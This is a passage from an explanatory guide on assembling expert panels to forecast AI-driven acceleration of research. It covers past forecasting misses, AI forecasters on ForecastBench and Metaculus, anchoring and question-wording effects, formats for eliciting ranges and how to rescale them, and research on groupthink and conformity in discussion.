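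Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than experts do, so including them on a panel may not supply a cautious view. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. FRI also asked panellists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and experts' by 0.20.

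### AI researchers and the Riemann hypothesis

The most striking miss came from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which had an unusually large sample and was reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day, about 28 years before the median date.

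A single early event cannot show that a median was unreasonable, because someone whose median is 2054 may still give a 10% chance of success by 2027. But other forecasts of the same achievement were also low. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and Todd gave 7%. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026, months before the proof, put the chance for that year at 5%.

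LEAP's experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less. The median of 60%, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, was close to few of their forecasts.

Poor sampling is unlikely to explain the researchers' error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, kept the topic vague in the invitation, paid respondents and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to reply and tended to expect advanced AI sooner. A perfect sample would therefore have given slightly earlier dates, but the difference would have been far less than 28 years.

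The dates also changed from one survey to the next. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 the median respondent expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem in 27 years, or about 2050. That was later than the 2022 estimate, while the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier. These shifts suggest that few respondents held a firm view on either question. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

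The Riemann proof also shows how much resolution rules matter. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Because Alpöge guided Claude's approach, the proof may not count there even after publication, but LEAP's wording easily covers it.

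### Whether insiders can judge their own speed-up

A trial by METR gives reason to doubt company insiders' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, even though insiders can see the effect firsthand. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts one of 38%.

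The slowdown appears to have ended. In a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025, developers who had also taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). METR considered the new figures unreliable because many developers did not submit tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving may have been larger.

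The difference between what the developers felt and what METR measured matters more for a panel, because skilled people misjudged work they had just finished. Anthropic's research staff could have made a similar error when they reported a fourfold gain in output in March 2026. METR's later figure of 1.9 does not show how large any such error was, because it measures how fast the models improve, not how much the staff produce.

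Research also gives people poor feedback on their own speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. An engineer notices at once that AI wrote a day's worth of code in ten minutes, but may find out only months later that the experiment was not worth running.

Organisers can learn more from insiders by asking for records than by asking for impressions. Useful records include the time from an idea to a finished experiment, the hours jobs wait for chips, and the share of AI-written code changes that people later reverse. Insiders can still forecast, but the panel should treat a statement like "AI makes me four times faster" as a claim to test.

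### AI forecasters as panel members

An AI forecaster is a system that searches for news and data on a question, reasons about it and gives a probability, often by combining the answers of several language models. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares such systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

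FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but FRI acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

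Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a different doubt, that a system could do very well on ForecastBench by copying market prices. About half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters receive the current market price for these. None of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August reliably beat the price after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median did not beat it either, so the result is weak evidence about which of the two is better at original judgment.

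A tournament run by Metaculus avoids both problems, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions over the same months and the AI systems have no access to the human forecasts. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03, a clear loss. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports AI team scores of −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for the summer, neither significantly different from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer. In May, the Metaculus review *AI Forecasting in 2026* was still skeptical of claims of parity, because most came from tests on past events whose outcomes could have leaked into the AI systems' sources.

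AI forecasters have therefore come close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Questions about acceleration take longer to resolve and are often conditional. Alexander, who talked to FRI's staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to believed these systems were still behind top superforecasters, and FRI was preparing a better test.

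AI forecasters, like human ones, have been weak at forecasting AI progress. One possible reason is that Metaculus tells its own AI systems that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most tournament questions, but on a question about explosive change it pushes the system towards "no" before it has looked at any evidence.

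Adding more AI forecasters is unlikely to correct such a tendency, because many of them use the same few language models and the same news. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. Some companies that build AI forecasters also have a stake in the answer. xAI and Google DeepMind both entered systems in ForecastBench, and a panel on automated research would be forecasting those companies' progress.

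An organiser can still usefully include two or three strong AI forecasters from different developers. The organiser should report their forecasts separately from the human ones and record the model, date and instructions. AI forecasters can answer repeated questions with little effort, so the organiser can check whether their answers are consistent. Suppose a system gives AI a 40% chance of succeeding at month-long research projects, and puts the chance of acceleration at 30% after a success and 10% after a failure. Its overall probability of acceleration should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%, or 18%. If it answers 30% when asked directly, it has mishandled at least one of the questions. The organiser has good reason to leave out a forecast that fails this check, though one that passes may still be inaccurate.

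### From benchmarks to acceleration

Nearly all of these track records concern benchmarks, revenue or events in the wider world. The 2022 tournament gives little support for letting the best FrontierMath forecasters decide the question of acceleration too. FRI compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Extinction by 2100 is a more distant subject than research speed in 2029, so the finding does not rule out a link between accuracy and views on acceleration, but nobody has yet shown one.

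A small example with invented numbers shows why the link could be weak. Suppose an organiser considers three views of the next two years, and gives each a starting probability and a chance of fast benchmark progress if it is right. Benchmarks then rise fast. The last column shows the updated probabilities, calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

| View | Before | Chance of fast benchmark progress | After |
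|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks rise fast and research accelerates | 20% | 80% | 36% |
| Benchmarks rise fast but research does not accelerate | 30% | 80% | 53% |
| Benchmarks rise slowly and research does not accelerate | 50% | 10% | 11% |

The benchmark results raise the probability of acceleration from 20% to 36%. All of the increase comes from the view that benchmarks would improve slowly. People who expect benchmarks to soar while chips hold research back forecast the results just as well as people who expect an intelligence explosion, so the odds between those two views are still three to two. Much of the serious disagreement in late 2026 is between these two groups.

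Better test questions would separate them. An organiser could ask how much a new model will shorten a research project in a randomised trial, how long experiments will wait for chips, or how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result will fall. Forecasters who do well on such questions have shown some understanding of what limits research. Cooke's classical model, which has its own section, turns such scores into weights.

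### Putting the panel together

The size of the panel should depend on its purpose. Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If each forecast has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten people's forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of one person's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. Past misses on AI progress were nearly all in the same direction, which suggests that shared errors are large. For a panel that will discuss its reasons, 12 to 20 people are usually enough, and spending time finding someone who thinks differently helps more than doubling the panel's size.

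Comparing groups requires many more people. If half of a group of 20 holds some view, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. The margin is about 11 points for the 76 computer scientists in LEAP and about 5 for all 339 experts. These margins measure only how well a sample represents the group it was drawn from. The survey of 1,580 researchers measured their opinion quite precisely, but that opinion was wrong by decades.

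Job titles are a poor guide to people's views, because two academics may disagree more than an academic and an insider. Before sending invitations, an organiser can ask each candidate for a rough probability of acceleration and the main thing they expect to speed up or slow down research. If no candidate thinks that chips are the bottleneck, or none expects an explosion within three years, the organiser should look for someone who does. People who hold a view can also suggest its best advocate. This kind of panel is good for comparing arguments, but its median does not show what the field believes, because the organiser chose how many people would hold each view. The organiser should report how many people they invited from each group and how many accepted.

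Every panellist should disclose their employer, any shares or paid work connected with AI companies, any forecasts they have already made in public, and who recommended them. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove most of the people with inside knowledge, so it is better to include them and publish the result both with and without their forecasts. Forecasters who work with AI systems have interests to declare too. de Neufville (2026) sets a good example in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, disclosing work with the AI forecasting company Preseen in the same sentence that reports the company's third place in a tournament.

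Where their employers allow it, insiders should give two forecasts, one based on everything they know and one based only on public information. If an insider gives 40% and 15%, the other panellists learn that evidence they cannot see accounts for most of that person's confidence. If both are 40%, the disagreement comes from something the whole panel can discuss.

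## Drawing numbers from each expert: anchoring, wording and overconfident ranges

Few experts have a probability of acceleration ready. They work it out on the spot, partly from what they know and partly from how the organiser asks the question. An insider who answers 40% to one version might have answered 25% to another, and the organiser could not tell from the answer alone how much the question had influenced it.

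### How strongly an earlier number pulls

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they saw earlier. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

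Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four anchoring questions to 36 groups of people and found a significant effect in every group. Average estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. However, the anchors were true statements, so some people may reasonably have taken the numbers as hints. For example, people who read that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants estimated about 1 million on average, while those who read that it had fewer than 5 million estimated 3 million.

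The most complete review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results and finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remains large after correcting for publication bias. It also finds that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, as in the 1974 experiment, or a number that people merely happen to see. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a forum post, mentions a much larger replication of one experiment on such incidental numbers, which found no effect. The effect is also weaker in *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something and finds a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

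Researchers disagree about whether rewards for accuracy weaken anchoring. The fifty-year review links them to smaller effects, but *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which varied the conditions directly among 1,968 people, found that they made little or no difference. Putting the anchor and the question on separate pages hardly helped either. Extreme anchors had larger effects, uninformative anchors had smaller ones, and people who felt they knew the subject were less affected. An organiser therefore has much more reason to worry about a relevant forecast from a respected source than about irrelevant numbers that experts happen to see.

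Expertise protects only partly against anchoring. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) combined 29 studies of decisions such as prison terms and damages. The anchoring effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that included a group with no anchor and 0.91 in the others. They saw signs of publication bias and early evidence that legal training might weaken the effect. In some of the experiments they review, participants, including professional judges, gave sentences closer to a prosecutor's demand even when they knew the demand was random. Sentencing resembles forecasting an intelligence explosion in that the evidence may suggest a high or low number but rarely a particular one.

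### Likely anchors in forecasts of AI research

Suppose an organiser asks panellists to forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by the end of 2027, and attaches a chart. If the chart projects forward from November's 27 hours using the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the line ends at about 350 hours. If it uses METR's earlier estimate of 131 days, the line ends at about 230 hours. Both lines are defensible, and a panellist who sees only one will probably start from it.

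In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise organisers to hold back trends and past data until the experts have given a first answer. This helps less with forecasts of automated AI research, because many panellists will already know METR's chart or have read *AI 2027*. Organisers can at least ask panellists to write down which published forecasts they remember.

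The group's median from a first round is also an anchor, and it puts some pressure on panellists to conform, which the next section covers. But the median is evidence too, so a panellist who moves towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. People also anchor on their own first answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that experts in several elicitations stayed close to theirs and moved only when they heard good reasons.

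Even descriptions without numbers can anchor people. LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios drew this objection because even the slow one included a great deal of progress. Indirect evidence that a list of options can have this effect comes from an experiment repeated by Klein and colleagues, in which people used a scale of either low or high amounts to report how much television they watched. People given the low scale were less likely to report more than two and a half hours a day, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People seem to treat the middle of a scale as normal, and LEAP's panellists may have treated "moderate" the same way.

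Bouchard wanted the lowest scenario to describe little or no further progress. A member of FRI's team replied that they thought the panellists were sophisticated enough to understand "best matching", and that every extra scenario makes the survey longer. Neither argument shows whether the choice of scenarios changed the answers, or by how much. To measure that, the organisers would have to give each randomly chosen half of the panel a different version. FRI said it was building tests of wording into LEAP.

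### Wording and answer scales in surveys about AI

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group answered the same question about every *occupation*, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the occupation date should be no later than the task date. Yet the occupation date was more than 60 years later in this survey and in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

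Nobody knows why, partly because the two versions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may have anchored on the distant date they gave for that last job. Answers about when AI will "do every task in AI research" may therefore not be interchangeable with answers about when it will "replace AI researchers".

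A second comparison is cleaner, because Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random. Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each. The other half were given three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated a probability for each. Answers from the first group put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task 17 years away, while answers from the second put it 34 years away. The survey's published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends partly on how many people received each version.

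Questions about an intelligence explosion are just as sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues presented an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave an "even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years. One person could consistently give all three answers, because the argument is only that progress *could* speed up. But a newspaper could report the same survey as a 50%, 20% or 80% chance of an explosion.

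The largest shift came from changing the answer scale and the examples shown with it. According to Bouchard, FRI published a survey in 2023 that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percent. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as a lightning strike. Because the scale and the examples changed together, we can't tell which mattered more. People who answer in percent may be reluctant to type several zeros after a decimal point, and an example like lightning may anchor people on tiny numbers.

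The FRI team member considered this a problem of measuring very low probabilities rather than of wording in general. That seems right for a threefold acceleration, since most forecasts of it are well above 1%. The problem is more serious for the extreme events in the pilot by METR and FRI, for which the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5%. Asking for forecasts of those events in both forms would show whether a forecaster distinguishes 0.5% from 0.005%.

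### Ranges that catch the truth too rarely

An expert's ranges are overconfident if they contain the truth less often than the expert's stated confidence implies. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues collected ranges from epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists on quantities in their own fields (*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, 2010). The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

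Organisers can partly correct overconfident ranges by changing how they ask for them. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which people gave better ranges when they considered the lower and upper ends separately. People were also less overconfident when they gave a range first and then said how sure of it they were than when they had to give a range for a fixed confidence level such as 90%.

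The four-step format builds on these findings. For a quantity, such as a task length, each expert gives four numbers in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best estimate
4. their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the truth

Hemming and colleagues use the word "plausible" to discourage experts from giving uselessly wide limits. They start the confidence scale at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, which people rarely mean. They do not define "best estimate", so one expert may give the most likely value and another an average. An organiser who plans to combine the answers should ask for the 50% quantile.

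For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the last step and ask only for the lowest, highest and best probability. A fourth answer would be a probability about a probability, which is hard to interpret and impossible to check, since the event will either happen or not. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for the lowest and highest probabilities to make experts think about how they could be wrong, but would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They call the supposed benefit "sensible but insufficiently tested", and note that the advice in Cooke's model is not to ask for these limits at all.

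Evidence for the four-step format is encouraging but limited. Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues compared it, in two of their studies with 58 experts in total, with a format that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

Asking for the limits before the best estimate seems to matter little. Mandel and colleagues tested the order in three experiments with 550 members of online panels. Best estimates missed the truth by about 20 percentage points when people gave them last and about 22 when they gave them first. Only one of nine separate comparisons was statistically significant, and the order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on how often they contained the truth. The participants were members of the public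 answering questions such as how many of an adult's bones are in the head, so AI experts might respond differently. Still, an organiser who wants ranges anyway can ask for them first without losing anything.

Haran developed a different format, in which the organiser divides all possible values into intervals and the expert gives each one a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. This format reduced overconfidence and sometimes removed it. It also suits a quantity with a long upper tail, because the expert has to consider the extreme values. But the organiser has to choose the intervals, and the television experiment suggests that the choice could shift the answers.

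### Rescaling a range from 70% to 90%

Experts who choose their own confidence levels produce ranges that an organiser can't compare directly. The usual solution is to stretch or shrink each range to a common level. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best estimate, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the level the organiser wants, the new limits are

lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

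upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose an expert forecasts METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2027, giving a lowest value of 40 hours, a highest of 400 and a best estimate of 120, and is 70% confident in the range. To convert this to a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 90/70, or about 1.29. The lower limit becomes 120 − 80 × 1.29, or about 17 hours, and the upper limit becomes 120 + 280 × 1.29, or about 480 hours.

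The lower limit is impossible because METR has already published a time horizon of 27 hours, and the record can't drop below that. The error comes from scaling hours additively, when time horizons grow by doubling. Rescaling the ratios makes more sense. The best estimate is 3 times the lowest value, and the highest is 3.33 times the best estimate. Raising both ratios to the power 90/70 gives 4.1 and 4.7, which produces a range from 29 to about 560 hours.

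Both versions assume that the width of a range, in hours or in doublings, grows in proportion to the expert's confidence. That would be true if the expert thought all values on the same side of the best estimate were equally likely, including those well outside the original range. But most people think values become less likely the further they are from the best estimate. With a bell curve, a 90% range is 1.59 times as wide as a 70% range, whereas scaling in proportion to confidence would make it only 1.29 times as wide.

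| Range | Lower limit (hours) | Upper limit (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own answer, 70% | 40 | 400 |
| Rescaled to 90%, in hours | 17 | 480 |
| Rescaled to 90%, in ratios | 29 | 560 |
| Rescaled to 90%, in ratios with a bell curve | 21, so cut off at 27 | 810 |

The upper limit ranges from 480 to 810 hours, though the expert's answer has not changed. Rescaling also assumes that the expert's stated 70% confidence is accurate. When Mandel and colleagues rescaled their participants' ranges to 80%, the ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time. They also cite a study in which people's 70% ranges were well calibrated but their 90% ranges were too narrow, so stretching a range further may be riskier. The organiser should send the rescaled range back and ask whether the expert thinks there is a one in ten chance that the truth lies outside it. If not, the expert can replace it.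 The organiser can also use scores on seed questions, as Cooke's model does, to judge how far to trust the stated confidence.

### A sequence for collecting the numbers

Before sending any evidence, the organiser can ask each panellist for a rough private estimate, to record where they started. The background pack that follows should contain evidence that points in different directions, such as METR's time horizons and Google DeepMind's October report of no significant speed-up, and at least two trend lines if it contains any. Panellists then revise their estimates, still in private. If the estimates move closer together, part of the disagreement was about facts. If they stay apart, the panellists probably differ in their causal models or starting assumptions, although some may be sticking to their first number.

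Practice questions should use the same format as the real ones and have answers that the organiser can reveal straight away, so that experts see how often their ranges miss. Hanea and colleagues suggest mixing questions from the field with neutral ones, such as sport or weather. A good practice question for this panel would be how much computing power a particular 2024 model used in training. The evidence that practice with feedback helps comes mostly from students. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students forecasting American football. Training this short takes little of the panel's time, but an organiser shouldn't count on a large improvement.

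For the real questions, each person should write down their answers before hearing anyone else's. The main elicitation methods agree on this. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, which in the four-step format means up to 80 numbers from each person.

Panellists should record their reasons with each answer, including what they took the question to mean. Two people who seem to disagree about "replacing a researcher" may have imagined different jobs, in which case the organiser can fix the wording before the next round. In *Who to Trust?*, Hemming and Burgman also recommend asking experts why their first answer might be wrong, which can turn up information they had overlooked. Someone who expects rapid acceleration could describe a world in which it has not happened by 2030, and a sceptic could describe one in which it has.

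Finally, the organiser checks whether each person's answers contradict one another. In the first two experiments by Mandel and colleagues, about a quarter of the answers were incomplete or impossible, such as a best estimate outside the person's own range. The share fell to 11% in the third, after they moved the task to the start of the survey and added reminders about the order of the values. Contradictions between questions are harder to notice. A panellist might name 2029 as the year by which a threefold acceleration is 50% likely, and later give it a 30% chance by the end of 2030. The organiser should show the panellist both answers and ask which one to keep, without suggesting a number that could become another anchor.

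These checks may improve accuracy more than the order of the questions does. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study that asked for four related probabilities and then adjusted them to obey the rules of probability. Accuracy improved by 0.96 standard deviations, more than three times the benefit of asking for the limits first.

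## Groupthink and conformity: how discussion changes a group's judgment

Once panellists have written down their private answers, the organiser has to decide whether to let them talk. Discussion can bring out evidence that only one person had, but it can also lead people to repeat a senior colleague's opinion. People often call the second outcome groupthink, although the psychologist Irving Janis meant something much more specific when he introduced the theory in 1971. Most of his theory has done badly in tests, but there is better evidence for several narrower effects of discussion.

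### What Janis claimed

Janis used the term "groupthink" for a strong drive towards agreement that suppresses criticism and leads a group to a bad decision. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out the causes, symptoms and results that Janis proposed. The main cause is cohesion, the strength of members' attachment to the group, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. Other causes lie in how the group works, and include isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a solution, the lack of a methodical procedure, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The rest come from stress, such as when members face an outside threat and have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or when recent failures have lowered their self-esteem.

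These causes are supposed to produce eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, believe that their group is morally right and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep their doubts to themselves and wrongly believe that everyone agrees, while some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group. As a result, the group considers too few options and objectives, ignores the risks of its choice and does not reconsider the options it rejected. It also searches poorly for information, favours evidence that supports its choice and makes no contingency plans.

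Janis wrote that groupthink should be diagnosed only when practically all of its symptoms are present, along with its causes and the poor decision process. He also limited the theory to very stressful decisions, such as those about war. It hardly applies to a forecasting panel that meets for an afternoon, but it might apply to the leaders of an AI company deciding whether to pause training while rivals catch up.

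### How little of the model the tests confirmed

Janis developed the theory of groupthink from case studies. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that he compared four American policy failures, including Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs invasion, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. According to a McGraw Hill textbook, the political scientist Paul 't Hart objected that Janis chose disasters first and then looked for groupthink in them.

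Researchers were slow to test the theory in other ways. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in its first 25 years. None supported the whole chain from causes to symptoms to poor decisions, and few of the laboratory experiments produced bad decisions. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, ran the most complete test, videotaping 64 groups of four people and measuring every variable in the model. The results supported only two of the model's 23 predictions. Aldag adds that for seven of the others, the results were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

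Cohesion, the most important cause in the theory, had especially little support. Esser's review of 11 laboratory studies found weak evidence for it or none, and in some of the studies members of cohesive groups held back their doubts less than members of other groups. The evidence that leaders do harm by pushing their own solution was much more consistent, and there was some evidence that poor procedures do harm too. Aldag, a critic of the theory since the 1990s, would abandon the theory. Esser thought it too early to decide, partly because nobody had found a reliable way to measure the symptoms. Either way, an organiser has more reason to worry about who chairs the meeting and whether the chair speaks first than about whether the panellists like each other.

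### Five effects with better evidence

Conformity means going along with a group's answer against one's own judgment. Solomon Asch demonstrated it in the 1950s, and *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated his experiment with 210 people in Switzerland. Each participant sat in a row with five actors and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after hearing four of the actors answer. Almost nobody made a mistake when the actors were right. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The actors also influenced opinions on five political questions, where the share of participants who said yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the actors had said yes than when they had said no.

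Rewarding accuracy may not reduce conformity on a question as hard as the future of AI research. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment with 90 people in which paying people for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. People who are unsure and badly want to be right have some reason to trust the others.

**Deference to status** appears in an experiment Leana published in 1985 and Esser describes. Groups had to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Some leaders encouraged everyone to contribute, while others stated their preferred solution early. Groups whose leaders stated a preference early discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, but their members agreed with it less in private. Anyone who recorded only the group's decision would have overestimated the support for it.

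People can also copy earlier answers without any pressure from a leader. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) cites an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people chose songs to download. When they could see how often others had downloaded each song, almost any song of average quality could become a hit.

Copying earlier answers can make sense for each person and still harm the group. Suppose 20 panellists answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two say "yes", a third whose own evidence says "no" should still answer "yes", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two are both wrong, in which case all 20 will be wrong. If the 20 had answered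 privately, the majority would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

Groups can also **neglect facts that only one member holds**. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, also in Esser's review, groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each member received some facts the others lacked. Groups with a directive leader brought up fewer of the facts and proposed fewer solutions, whether the members were friends or strangers. On an AI panel, four insiders might each know of one project at their own company where automation failed. If none of them mentions their project, each will go on thinking it was an exception.

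Finally, discussion can move groups towards extremes, which psychologists call group polarisation. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had them discuss some of the questions in groups of five. Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the groups' averages moved further apart. The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence in favour of discussion.

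### Why experiments on social influence disagree

Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing information about other people's estimates did not significantly improve a group's average, even without leaders, arguments or a motive to conform. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. On some questions, people saw the others' estimates or the group's average between rounds, and on the rest they saw neither. Seeing this information greatly narrowed the spread of estimates. The truth had been in the middle of the group's range but ended up closer to the edge, and people became more confident.

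The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose AI has made research 2 times as fast, and three people estimate 1, 2 and 6. They then see one another's answers and change their estimates to 2, 3 and 4.

| | Group average | Error of group average | Average error of members | Variance of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
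| Before (1, 2, 6) | 3 | 1 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| After (2, 3, 4) | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The typical member is now closer to the truth, so the members have some reason to feel more confident. But the group's average is no more accurate, and the truth is at the bottom of the range of answers. A reader who saw only the second set of answers would think the experts had largely settled the question.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) also had people exchange only numbers, but found that this improved the group's estimates when everyone had the same number of contacts. People whose first answers were more accurate changed their answers less, so the others gradually moved towards those answers. When everyone saw the answer of one central person, the group moved towards that answer whether it was right or wrong.

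Navajas and colleagues let people exchange reasons as well. Each group of five had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. On questions they had not discussed, people's revised estimates improved by less than 3%, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain. The groups' answers also beat seven simple formulas for combining their members' first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments contributed most to their decisions.

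Exchanging numerical estimates improves a group's average if the people who hold firm are the accurate ones, which is not always the case. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) ran an experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Exchanging estimates improved the group's average in 45% of trials, no better than chance.

Whether open discussion helps depends more on where the truth lies relative to the first estimates. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát found that discussion improved the average in 69% of trials when most of the first estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, but in only 40% when most were on the other side. The most talkative member had a strong influence on the outcome but was no more accurate than anyone else. If influence is distributed more or less at random, it will usually pull the average towards the side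 where most people started.

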